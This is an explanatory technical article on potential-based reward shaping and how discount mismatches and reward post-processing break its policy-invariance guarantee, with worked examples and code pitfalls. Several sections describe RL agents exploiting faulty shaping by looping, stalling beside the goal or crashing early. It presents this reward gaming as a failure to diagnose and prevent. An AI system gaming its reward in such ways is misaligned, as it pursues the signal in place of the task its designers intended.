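# Discount mismatches and reward post-processing that break potential-based reward shaping

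## What potential-based shaping guarantees and what the code must do

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Potential-based reward shaping adds rewards during training without changing which behaviour is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this guarantee, and the formula is still used. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies it with help from a model that interprets images, and *PGPO* (2026) borrows the idea to assign credit to the separate turns of a long agent task. But the proof covers one exact formula, and training code often computes something slightly different.

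### States, rewards and returns

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (such as its square on a grid), takes an action a, lands in a new state s′ and receives a single number called the reward. The probability of each s′ depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The task reward, R, defines what the agent is supposed to achieve and excludes anything added to it later.

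A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every starting state. Many algorithms search for one by estimating Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state is then optimal.

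Some tasks run forever, but most practical ones are split into episodes that end at a terminal state, such as the robot reaching the goal or falling over.

### Why people add rewards, and how the bonus gets farmed

MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) gives the standard example of why shaping is used. An agent must travel from A to B, and the reward R is zero everywhere except close to B. The optimal policy under R is the one the designers want, but nearly every early attempt earns nothing, so the agent has little to learn from until it happens to reach B. Shaping adds a term F to the reward so that the agent gets useful feedback earlier. The agent trains on the shaped reward, R + F, but its designers still judge it on R alone.

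The obvious choice for F is a bonus for progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus whenever it was heading towards the goal. Ng and colleagues used this example when they asked which bonuses are safe.

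*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions that ends in a goal. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns +100, and there is no discount. Adding 3 to the reward for each step toward the goal makes a step forward worth +2, while a step back is still worth −1. An agent can then earn 1 per round trip by moving back and forth between two neighbouring positions, and if it does this indefinitely, its total reward exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

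This problem also affects modern algorithms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on two small grid mazes with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One group received a bonus whenever the straight-line distance to the goal shrank and no penalty when it grew. None of those 20 runs learned the task, because moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares gave about 2.0 in discounted bonus, while reaching the goal gave at most 1. When the same distance was used in the potential-based formula, only three of 20 runs failed to learn.

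### The theorem

The repair is to charge the agent for leaving a good state as much as it earned by entering. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, as a guess at how promising the state is (minus the distance to the goal is a common choice). Then set

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that with this F, the shaped problem has exactly the same optimal policies as the original. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any potential. A badly wrong potential may slow learning, but it cannot change which policies are optimal.

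They also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). A bonus of another form can still be harmless in a particular task, but it has no guarantee that holds for all environment dynamics. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a bonus whose expected value is the same for every state and action in a given environment, which is harmless there whatever its form. He also names Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the formula without γ, as one that lacks the general guarantee. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews several later constructions that are safe under extra assumptions, including one that adds an exploration bonus and subtracts all of it again before the episode ends.

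### Why the shaping terms cancel

Take any trajectory s_0, s_1, …, s_T and add up its shaping terms with the discount weights that the learner applies to them:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)], for t from 0 to T − 1

= [γΦ(s_1) + γ²Φ(s_2) + … + γ^TΦ(s_T)] − [Φ(s_0) + γΦ(s_1) + … + γ^{T−1}Φ(s_{T−1})]

= γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice in the discounted sum of shaping rewards, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. The two terms cancel because the γ inside F makes up for the one-step delay between them. This cancellation is called telescoping, and it leaves only −Φ(s_0) and γ^TΦ(s_T). The first term is fixed before the agent acts. The second goes to zero in an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, and it is zero in an episodic task if the last state has potential zero. In both cases, every policy's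 return from s_0 changes by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Routes A and B each take three steps from a state of potential 2 to a terminal state of potential 0, with γ = 0.9. Route A passes through states with potentials 5 and 8, and route B passes through states with potentials 1 and 3.

| Step | Weight | F on route A | Weighted | F on route B | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
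| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 1.98 | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −6.48 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −2.43 |
| Sum | | −3.3 | −2.00 | −2.4 | −2.00 |

The weighted sums both equal −Φ(s_0). The plain sums differ, but the theorem does not require them to match. Route A earns a much higher shaping reward than route B on the first step, which is the guidance shaping is meant to provide, and the last step cancels that advantage in the weighted sum.

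The discounted shaping terms around a loop generally don't sum to zero, although people expect them to. Suppose the agent on route A goes from the state with potential 5 to the one with potential 8 and back. The two shaping terms are 2.2 and 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5, and their discounted sum is −0.95. In general, the discounted sum over a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s_0 is (γ^L − 1)Φ(s_0).

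The −0.95 from the loop leaves the total shaping unchanged. From a state with potential 5, the discounted shaping over the rest of the episode always totals −5. The two-step detour delays that total, so it is discounted to 0.81 × −5 = −4.05, and −0.95 − 4.05 is again −5. With negative potentials the signs flip, so each loop adds a small positive amount that later shaping cancels in the same way. Bahrpeyma puts this more carefully than the common claim that a loop earns nothing from potential-based shaping: individual terms around a loop may be positive, but telescoping fixes the discounted sum, so no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

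### What happens to the Q-values

The same cancellation shows up in the Q-values, and there it also covers randomness in the environment. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

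Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ standing where the Q-values should stand. So the shaped Q-values are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The shift depends on the state and not on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best. As Klassen notes, the same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is nearly optimal for the task, within the same margin. According to the MIT handout, if F were the only reward, every policy would be optimal.

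Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping a Q-learner's rewards with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to its initial Q-values. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and, after each step, moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Wiewiora compared a learner that starts from some table Q_0 and receives the shaping terms with one that starts from Q_0 + Φ and receives no shaping. If both get the same experience, every update changes both tables by the same amount, so they always differ by Φ(s). Any rule that picks actions by the differences between Q-values in a state therefore behaves identically in both, including greedy, ε-greedy and softmax. In this sense, correct shaping provides initial guesses that experience goes on to correct. Bahrpeyma warns against extending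 the equivalence to arbitrary learning rules or to neural networks.

Shaping can change training even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, where stepping into lava ended the episode, the straight-line potential raised the share of early training episodes ending in lava from 0.225 to 0.533. Their potentials were negative, so stepping from a square with potential −0.5 into lava, which had potential 0, gave an immediate shaping reward of +0.5. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards had the same sum whether the episode ended in lava or at the goal, so lava was never the better choice, but a near-random agent early in training had not yet learned this.

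### What the code has to get right

The derivation uses four facts about the reward that reaches the learner. Each is a condition on the code.

1. The discount in F is the learner's own. There are really two numbers here: the learner's discount, γ_L, by which the learning algorithm devalues reward for each step of delay, and the shaping discount, γ_S, which the programmer typed into the shaping function (it equals 1 if the programmer left it out). The middle terms cancel only if γ_S = γ_L. Otherwise a residual stays behind at each step, in proportion to the potential of the state just entered.

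2. A state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it. A fixed Φ meets this automatically. A potential that changes during training can meet it too, by a 2012 result of Devlin and Kudenko that Bahrpeyma sets out: the code must use the new version of Φ for the arrival and then that same version for the next departure. Trouble comes with replay buffers, the stores of past steps from which many algorithms relearn. Code that refreshes the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential breaks the chain. Refreshing both gives a valid shaping term for the current Φ, though the learner then faces a target that moves whenever Φ does.

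3. Terminal states have potential zero. This is a convention, and the reason for it is that γ^TΦ(s_T) would otherwise depend on where the episode ended: in an example from Grześ, potentials of 1000 and 10 at two exits make the agent prefer the exit that pays 0 to the one that pays 100. Practice differs for episodes that a time limit cuts short. Grześ sets the last potential to zero there as well, and so do Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary value. Zero suits a learner that treats the cut-off as a real ending. The ordinary value suits one that fills in an estimate of what would have followed.

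4. Nothing downstream changes the discounted sum in a way that depends on the path. Clipping each reward to a fixed range does this, and so can dividing rewards by a running estimate of their scale. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, is candid on the point. Its extra signal has the potential-based form with γ = 1, but a normalisation step follows, and the paper accordingly offers the theorem as an argument for the form of the signal and not as a guarantee for the whole method.

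Multiplying the shaped reward by a positive constant is always safe if the constant applies to both R and F and stays the same throughout training. This multiplies every return by that constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. However, Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes can end, because a longer episode includes the constant more times.

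## What a missing or wrong discount does to the agent's incentives

Suppose the code computes the shaping term with one discount, γ_S, while the learning algorithm uses another, γ_L. Adding and subtracting γ_LΦ(s′) splits the result into two parts:

γ_SΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ_LΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_S − γ_L)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is the correct shaping term, which telescopes and doesn't change the ranking of policies. The residual, (γ_S − γ_L)Φ(s′), is an ordinary reward for arriving in s′, and the agent receives it on every step of the episode. A mismatch therefore changes the agent's task by adding a recurring reward or penalty for being in certain states. If the programmer left the discount out, γ_S is 1 and the residual is (1 − γ_L)Φ(s′). With γ_L = 0.99, that is one per cent of the potential per step.

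Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built such a reward on purpose. Their learner uses a smaller discount than the task's, and they add to the reward a guess at the next state's long-term value, multiplied by the difference between the two discounts. They show that, apart from a correct shaping term, this equals shaping with the task's discount while learning with the smaller one, which is the identity above read from right to left.

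### Why the small term is there

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the correct formula into a progress term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). Leaving out the discount removes the per-step term.

Someone might want to delete the discount because its effect looks like a bug in a training log. One of the potentials was minus the shortest-path distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start. With γ = 0.99, the per-step term gives the agent a reward of 0.01 times its relative distance on every step, even if it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, so the reward is larger when the agent is further from the goal. Summed without discounting, an agent that stays as far away as it started receives 3.24 from this term over a 324-step episode, while an agent that succeeds in 20 steps receives about 0.1.

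When the potential is negative, ending the episode gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), because the terminal state has potential zero. Discounting makes this reward worth less the later it comes, and the small shaping rewards for each step of delay exactly make up the loss. Without them, each step of delay carries a penalty that isn't in the original task.

No other potential makes the faulty version a correct shaping term. The residual depends only on the state the agent enters, whereas a correct shaping term also depends on the state it leaves, unless its potential is constant. The converse that Ng and colleagues proved therefore applies, and the faulty version has no general guarantee of preserving the optimal policy. If Φ is the same in every non-terminal state, the residual is a constant reward per step, which is harmless in an endless task but, as Müller and Kudenko warn, not when episodes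 can end.

### How far a mismatch can shift the comparison of two policies

Define the average potential of a policy π as

Φ_avg(π) = (1 − γ_L) E[Φ(s_1) + γ_LΦ(s_2) + γ_L²Φ(s_3) + …],

where a finished episode counts as sitting at potential zero forever. The weights add up to 1, so this is a true average over the states the agent visits, with early states counting for more. The discounted sum of the residuals is then κΦ_avg(π), where

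κ = (γ_S − γ_L)/(1 − γ_L).

With terminal potentials at zero, the whole effect of the mismatch fits on one line:

shaped return of π = task return of π − Φ(s_0) + κΦ_avg(π).

Take two policies that start in the same state. The term −Φ(s_0) drops out of the comparison, and the mismatch shifts the gap between them by κ times the difference in their average potentials. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. So the shift is at most

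|γ_S − γ_L|/(1 − γ_L) × (largest potential − smallest potential),

with the terminal zero included among the potentials if episodes can end. Two policies reach this limit when one goes straight to the highest potential and stays there, while the other goes straight to the lowest.

The same expression bounds how much task return the agent can lose. A policy that is optimal for the faulty reward must gain at least as much from the residual as it gives up in task return, so its task return falls short of the true optimum by at most the bound. If every other policy's task return is lower than the best policy's by more than the bound, the best policy remains optimal under the faulty reward.

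The size of κ, ignoring its sign, for some common discounts is:

| Learner's discount | γ_S = 0.9 | γ_S = 0.99 | γ_S = 0.999 | γ_S = 1 (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ_L = 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| γ_L = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| γ_L = 0.999 | 99 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

As the last column shows, leaving out the discount can cause a loss as large as the full range of Φ, however close γ_L is to 1. Leaving out a discount of 0.999 produces a smaller residual per step than leaving out one of 0.9 (0.1% of the potential instead of 10%). But a learner with γ_L = 0.999 also takes about 1,000 future steps into account instead of about 10, and the two effects cancel.

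This holds for an agent that can keep collecting reward indefinitely. If every episode instead stops after 100 steps and the learner treats the stop as a real ending, the omission can cause a loss of at most about 0.63 of the range at γ_L = 0.99 and about 0.09 at γ_L = 0.999. If the learner adds an estimate of what would have followed the stop, it behaves as though the episode continued, and the loss can again reach the full range.

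The lower left of the table, where the shaping discount is smaller than the learner's, is worse. There the magnitude of κ can be many times larger than 1, whereas κ never exceeds 1 when the shaping discount is the larger of the two. This follows from the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that a discount lets the learner take into account. κ equals 1 minus the learner's horizon divided by the shaping horizon. With γ_L = 0.999 and γ_S = 0.99, the horizons are 1,000 and 100, so κ is −9 and the comparison of two policies can shift by nine times the range of Φ. Whenever the shaping horizon is less than half the learner's, the wrong discount has a larger worst case than no discount.

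For example, suppose an agent in a 300-step corridor receives a reward of 1 at the far end. The potential Φ is the share of the corridor it has covered, from 0 at the start to almost 1 just before the end, and γ_L is 0.999. Standing at the start forever earns 0 under every version of the shaping term, because the potential there is 0. Walking to the end earns 0.74 with correct shaping and 0.86 if the discount is missing, so the agent should walk in both cases. With γ_S = 0.99, walking earns −0.36 and the best plan is to stay at the start, so using this familiar value is worse here than omitting the discount. From about a third of the way along, the shaping reward for a step forward is negative, because the small gain in potential no longer covers the 1% that the wrong discount takes off.

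### Discounts that are almost equal

The closest published analysis of a discount mismatch comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Its algorithms must assume a discount for the agent they observe. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong.

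Their example has three states. From s_0 the agent can go to s_2 directly or through s_1. State s_1 has potential x, and the other two have potential zero. Shaping with a discount γ_1 adds γ_1x to the reward for the step into s_1 and subtracts x from the reward for the step out. If the agent also discounts with γ_1, the two amounts cancel in the discounted return. If it discounts with γ_2, the value of the detour changes by (γ_1 − γ_2)x, which is the residual for a single visit. A large enough x of the right sign reverses the agent's choice.

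They generalise this to every environment in which actions affect what happens next. For any two unequal discounts, however close, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong. They measure error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. They prove that no upper bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and 0.5 is about the distance between almost any two unrelated reward functions. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had presumed that nearly equal discounts would lead to similar optimal policies. The theorem, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates, rules that out as a general guarantee.

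The theorem describes the worst case over all potentials, and it relies on letting the potential grow as the discounts approach each other. A programmer shaping a reward has one particular potential and can look up its range, so the risk is smaller than the theorem suggests. Small mismatches are dangerous mostly because the agent can collect the residual repeatedly. In the three-state example, the agent passes through s_1 only once, so a gap of 0.01 between the discounts overturns a preference worth 1 only if x exceeds 100. If the agent could stay in s_1, an x just above 1 would be enough at γ_L = 0.99 with the discount left out of the shaping term.

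### Which way the residual pushes the agent

The residual is a product of two numbers, and each can have either sign.

| | Potential positive | Potential negative |
|---|---|---|
| γ_S larger than γ_L (includes leaving γ out) | Each step pays. The agent lingers, preferably where the potential is high. | Each step costs. The agent wants the episode to end, and until then prefers states where the potential is high, that is, close to zero. |
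| γ_S smaller than γ_L | Each step costs. The agent wants the episode to end, and until then prefers states where the potential is low. | Each step pays. The agent lingers, preferably where the potential is low. |

In the bottom row, the shaping discount is too small. Φ is a guess at how promising a state is, so over the long run this rewards the agent for avoiding promising states. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the residual outweighs the task reward, the agent does best to settle in the corner furthest from the goal.

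A mismatch also makes the zero point of the potential matter. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that under correct shaping, adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential lowers the discounted return of every episode that reaches a terminal state by exactly c. Under a mismatch, the same constant adds (γ_S − γ_L)c to every step that doesn't end the episode, which can move a task from one column of the table to the other.

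Müller and Kudenko recommend adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential, which gives the agent an extra b on every step except the last and can speed up learning. If the code leaves γ out, the constant cancels on those steps and the agent doesn't get the extra b. The constant then affects only the last step, where it adds b/(1 − γ) to the reward. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the agent gets a bonus of 10 for ending the episode, regardless of how it ends.

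### Procrastination: waiting beside the goal

Suppose an agent is next to the goal, in a state with potential 2. It can stay where it is or reach the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The learner's discount is 0.9.

With correct shaping, finishing earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1. Each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, for a discounted total of −2 if the agent waits forever. Finishing is better by 1, as it is in the task itself. If the shaping term omits the discount, finishing still earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, but each step of waiting earns 2 − 2 = 0, so waiting forever is better by 1.

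The agent could also wait for a while and then finish:

| Steps waited before finishing | Task return | Correct shaping | Without γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.10 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −1.65 | −0.35 |
| Forever | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |

Correct shaping subtracts 2 from every row. Leaving out the discount reverses the order of the rows, so the agent always gets a higher return by waiting one more step than by finishing now.

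The agent gains shaping reward for the potential of 2 when it enters the state and loses 2 when it finishes. Because the agent discounts future rewards, delaying the loss makes it count for less. Correct shaping subtracts 0.2 for each step the agent waits, which removes the advantage of delay. If the shaping term omits the discount, waiting carries no penalty, so the agent does best by never finishing.

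The general condition follows from the same comparison. Write g for the goal reward. Finishing earns g − Φ. Waiting earns (γ_S − 1)Φ per step, or −Φ(1 − γ_S)/(1 − γ_L) in total. The agent prefers to stall if

Φ(γ_S − γ_L)/(1 − γ_L) > g.

If the discount is missing, this condition becomes Φ > g, so the agent stalls if the potential just before the goal is larger than the reward for reaching it. This can easily happen by accident: if a programmer uses the percentage of the task completed as the potential and sets the goal reward to 1, the potential just before the goal is almost 100 times the reward. If the potential equals the true optimal value, the agent is indifferent between stalling and reaching the goal, because the value of the last state before the goal is g.

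The condition also applies when the potential is negative and the shaping discount is too small. With γ_L = 0.999, γ_S = 0.99 and a potential of −0.5, the left side is −0.5 × −9 = 4.5, so the agent will pass up a goal reward of 1, or even 4.

An agent can stall even if no action leaves the state unchanged, by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares. The condition then depends on the discounted average of the potentials along the loop. A time penalty in the task reward discourages stalling. With a penalty of c per step, the right side of the condition rises to g + γ_Lc/(1 − γ_L), and in the example above a penalty of 0.12 per step is enough to make finishing the better choice again.

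A related problem affects reward code written by language models. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had large language models write shaping rewards for grid mazes and simulated robots. They note that these rewards do not enforce the discount correction and so lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. They also warn that bonuses repeated on every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. The rewards contain other non-potential terms, such as penalties for stagnation, so the results do not isolate the effect of the discount.

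### Rushing: crashing to collect sooner

Now let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. The agent starts ten steps away, the learner's discount is again 0.9, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The agent can also crash immediately, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode.

With correct shaping, both plans receive the same total from the shaping terms, −Φ(s_0) = 10. Walking also earns the goal reward, which is worth 0.9^9 = 0.39 because it arrives on the tenth step, so its total is 10.39. Crashing earns 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should walk.

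Without the discount in the shaping term, each step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 1. Ten steps add 6.51 to the discounted return, and the goal reward brings the total for walking to 6.90. Crashing takes the agent from a potential of −10 to the terminal potential of zero, so it collects all ten units immediately. It still earns 9 in total, so the agent does better by crashing than by walking to the goal.

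Timing is again the cause. Both plans collect ten units of potential, but the walker receives them one by one, so the later ones are discounted. Correct shaping compensates for this by giving 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9 for the first step, of which 1 is for progress and 0.9 makes up for the delay of the nine units still to come. Leaving out γ removes this compensation, which totals 3.49 in discounted terms over the whole walk. That is more than the true advantage of walking over crashing, 1.39, so the agent crashes. It would choose to walk only if the crash penalty exceeded 3.10.

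With γ_L = 0.99, the agent still walks from ten steps away when the discount is missing, because walking returns 10.48 and crashing returns 9. From 21 steps away, it crashes. A discount closer to 1 makes the problem start at a greater distance but doesn't remove it if the potential grows with distance.

The same incentive that favours crashing also favours other ways to end the episode early, such as taking a short route with a high risk of failure instead of a long safe one, or giving up on the task. A time penalty in the task reward helps against procrastination but makes rushing worse, because the residual adds to the penalty at each step.

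### When the error does no harm

If the learner doesn't discount, the shaping term can omit its discount, because γ_S = 1 is the correct value. Learning without a discount is possible when episodes are sure to end, and Grześ shows that the potentials cancel in the same way with γ = 1. An algorithm that trains with a discount of 0.99 is a discounted learner even if its designers score the finished agent by the plain sum of rewards. Using a shaping discount of 0.99 with an undiscounted learner is a serious mistake. It leaves a residual of −0.01Φ(s′) on every step, and because later residuals aren't discounted, 1,000 steps at potential 1 reduce the agent's return by 10.

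Using a smaller potential also helps. In the rushing example, dividing the distance by its starting value of ten reduces the range of Φ to 1. Without the discount, walking then earns 1.04 and crashing earns 0, so the agent correctly chooses to walk. Scaling down the potential also weakens its guidance, but it is the simplest way to keep the worst-case distortion smaller than the differences that matter in the task.

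Those differences can also be large to begin with. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to run with γ_L = 0.99 and deliberately set γ_S to 1. According to their reward tables, the three potentials, for body orientation, height and leg joints, add up to at most 6, so the residual is at most 0.06 per step. The robot earns up to 15 per step for following the commanded speed and turning rate, and loses 100 if it falls. It would therefore gain nothing by giving up more than 0.4% of the maximum tracking reward to collect the residual. The residual also rewards the robot for staying upright at the right height, which it needs to do anyway.

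When two behaviours earn the same task reward, even a tiny residual from the shaping determines which one the agent prefers. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava maze, falling into lava and never finding the goal both earn a task reward of 0. Correct shaping gives 0.5 for stepping into the lava from a square with potential −0.5. Staying on that square gives 0.005 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.5 if the agent stays forever. Without the discount in the shaping term, staying would give nothing, while stepping into the lava would still give 0.5. Reaching the goal might remain the best policy overall, but an agent that hasn't yet found the goal would have an incentive to enter the lava early.

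Finally, a mismatch can be harmless when the potential is very good. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the potential equals the task's optimal value function, a learner with a smaller discount still finds a policy that is optimal under the task's own discount, γ_S. The residual then supplies exactly the long-term value that the smaller discount leaves out.

The result weakens quickly as the potential gets worse. If the potential is off by up to ε, ignoring any constant offset, the resulting loss is at most ε times the square of (1 − γ_L)/(1 − γ_S). For a task discount of 0.99 and a learner's discount of 0.9, that is 100ε. But the shape of the potential matters more than its accuracy. In a ten-state chain with a task discount of 0.9 and a learner's discount of 0.45, the learner still found the optimal policy when the potential was the value function of a random policy, because the random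 policy's values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal ones. It failed to find the optimal policy when the potential was the value function of a short-sighted policy, even though that policy had a higher return from the starting state than the random one.

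## Where a second discount enters the code

*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that the γ in the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) should be the discount in the agent's update rule. This is the factor by which the learner multiplies its estimate for the next state it stores. Tuning the discount, adding a second value estimate or repeating each action for several frames can all change this factor. The shaping function and the update rule are usually in different files, so changing one doesn't update the other. A mismatch is easy to miss because the shaping code can look correct, the program still runs, and the individual rewards still look reasonable.

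### A constant in the wrapper

Programmers often put shaping into a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the environment that can alter the reward on its way back. The wrapper contains a line such as

`reward += 0.99 * phi(next_state) - phi(state)`

which is correct as long as the learner also uses 0.99. Then someone tunes the learner's discount, and every step carries a residual of (0.99 − γ_L)Φ(s′). For an agent that stays at potential 1 forever, the residuals add up to +0.8 if γ_L is 0.95, to −1 if it is 0.995 and to −4 if it is 0.998. Each run in the search therefore trains on a slightly different task, and only the run at 0.99 trains on the intended one. The search may well conclude that 0.99 is the best discount for the problem when it is merely the one that matches the wrapper.

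Some training programs raise the discount during learning to lengthen the agent's horizon gradually. If γ_L climbs from 0.9 to 0.999 while the wrapper's discount stays at 0.99, the same total goes from +0.9 through zero to −9. A positive potential then rewards waiting early in training and penalizes it later.

This mismatch goes away if the wrapper reads the learner's current discount instead of keeping its own copy. A replay buffer needs another change, because each stored shaped reward was computed with the discount in use when the agent collected it. Once the discount changes, the stored reward exceeds the correct one by (γ_old − γ_new)Φ(s′). Storing the task reward and the two potentials separately, and computing F when the learner samples the step, removes this error. A changing discount then causes no further problem for shaping, because the shaped Q-values equal Q − Φ at every discount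 and the learner does not have to relearn the shift.

Library defaults can produce the same mismatch. In imitation, a Python library for learning rewards and policies from demonstrations, the class `ShapedRewardNet` requires the caller to supply a discount for the shaping term. Its convenience version, `BasicShapedRewardNet`, defaults to 0.99, so training the policy at 0.95 without changing the default creates a mismatch. The potential in `BasicShapedRewardNet` is a neural network, so its range, which determines the size of the error, isn't known in advance. The reward normaliser in Gymnasium, a standard library of environments, also has its own discount, which defaults to 0.99.

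A program can legitimately use one discount to compute its potentials and another in F, because the theorem allows any potential. Only the discount that multiplies Φ(s′) has to equal the learner's. The source file *rm_environment.py* adds rewards from a reward machine, a small state machine that tracks the agent's progress through a task. Its wrapper takes both `gamma`, which the comments describe as the environment's discount, and `rs_gamma`, the discount "for shaping the rewards". A user who sets both needs to know which one multiplies Φ(s′).

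### Several discounts, one reward stream

Some agents estimate more than one return at once, using a network with two value heads, which are separate outputs trained on the same experience. Suppose one head has a discount of 0.9 and the other 0.99. If both receive the task reward plus a shaping term computed with 0.99, the shaping is correct for the 0.99 head, but the 0.9 head gets an extra 0.09Φ(s′) on every step. Using the midpoint, 0.945, as the shaping discount is worse because it creates errors in both heads. For an agent that stays at potential 1, the discounted sum of these errors is +0.45 for the 0.9 head and −4.5 for the 0.99 head.

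No single number can serve both heads, so the environment should pass on the task reward, Φ(s) and Φ(s′), and each head should build its own term:

`target_i = r + gamma_i * phi_next - phi + gamma_i * value_i(next_state)`

Head i then learns its ordinary values minus Φ. If the agent chooses actions by a fixed weighted sum of the heads, shaping subtracts the same multiple of Φ(s) from the sum for every action in state s.

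*Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) trains several shaped learners in parallel on shared experience and defines the γ in F as the "main discounting factor". This definition is enough as long as every learner uses the main discount, but a learner with a different discount needs an F that uses that discount.

An agent that keeps different kinds of reward separate can use a different discount for each. Unity's *Reward Signals*, a documentation page for the company's machine-learning toolkit, describes a curiosity reward that has its own discount setting. The agent receives this reward for transitions it failed to predict. Shaping that a programmer adds to the environment's reward must use that reward's discount, whatever the curiosity setting is. A programmer could also give the shaping term its own value head. That head's correct value is −Φ(s) under every policy,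 provided that the head and the shaping formula use the same discount, which may differ from the task reward's discount.

### Actions that last several steps

In Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, the notion of an action expands to include options, which are whole policies that run for a period of time, such as "walk to the door". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the accounting for an option that lasts k steps. The learner discounts the rewards inside the option step by step, and it multiplies the value of the state where the option ends by γ^k. The shaping term for the whole option is therefore

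γ^kΦ(s_{t+k}) − Φ(s_t).

The easy mistake is to call the ordinary one-step shaping function on the first and last states of a k-step option, which adds an extra (γ − γ^k)Φ(s_{t+k}) to the reward. At γ = 0.99 and k = 4, this residual is about 3% of the potential per decision, and an agent that waits in one state collects a discounted total of 0.75 times the potential. With ten-step options, the total is 0.90. Leaving the discount out of the shaping term would give 1, so the mistake does nearly as much harm. If two options end in the same state and the potential there is positive, the agent also receives a larger residual for choosing the slower one.

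In *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner (2018) used the correct form. Their planner chooses among manoeuvres such as overtaking, merging and making room. The potential rises as the car approaches its desired lane and speed. They note that the k-step term equals the discounted sum of the one-step terms, so code can compute it either way.

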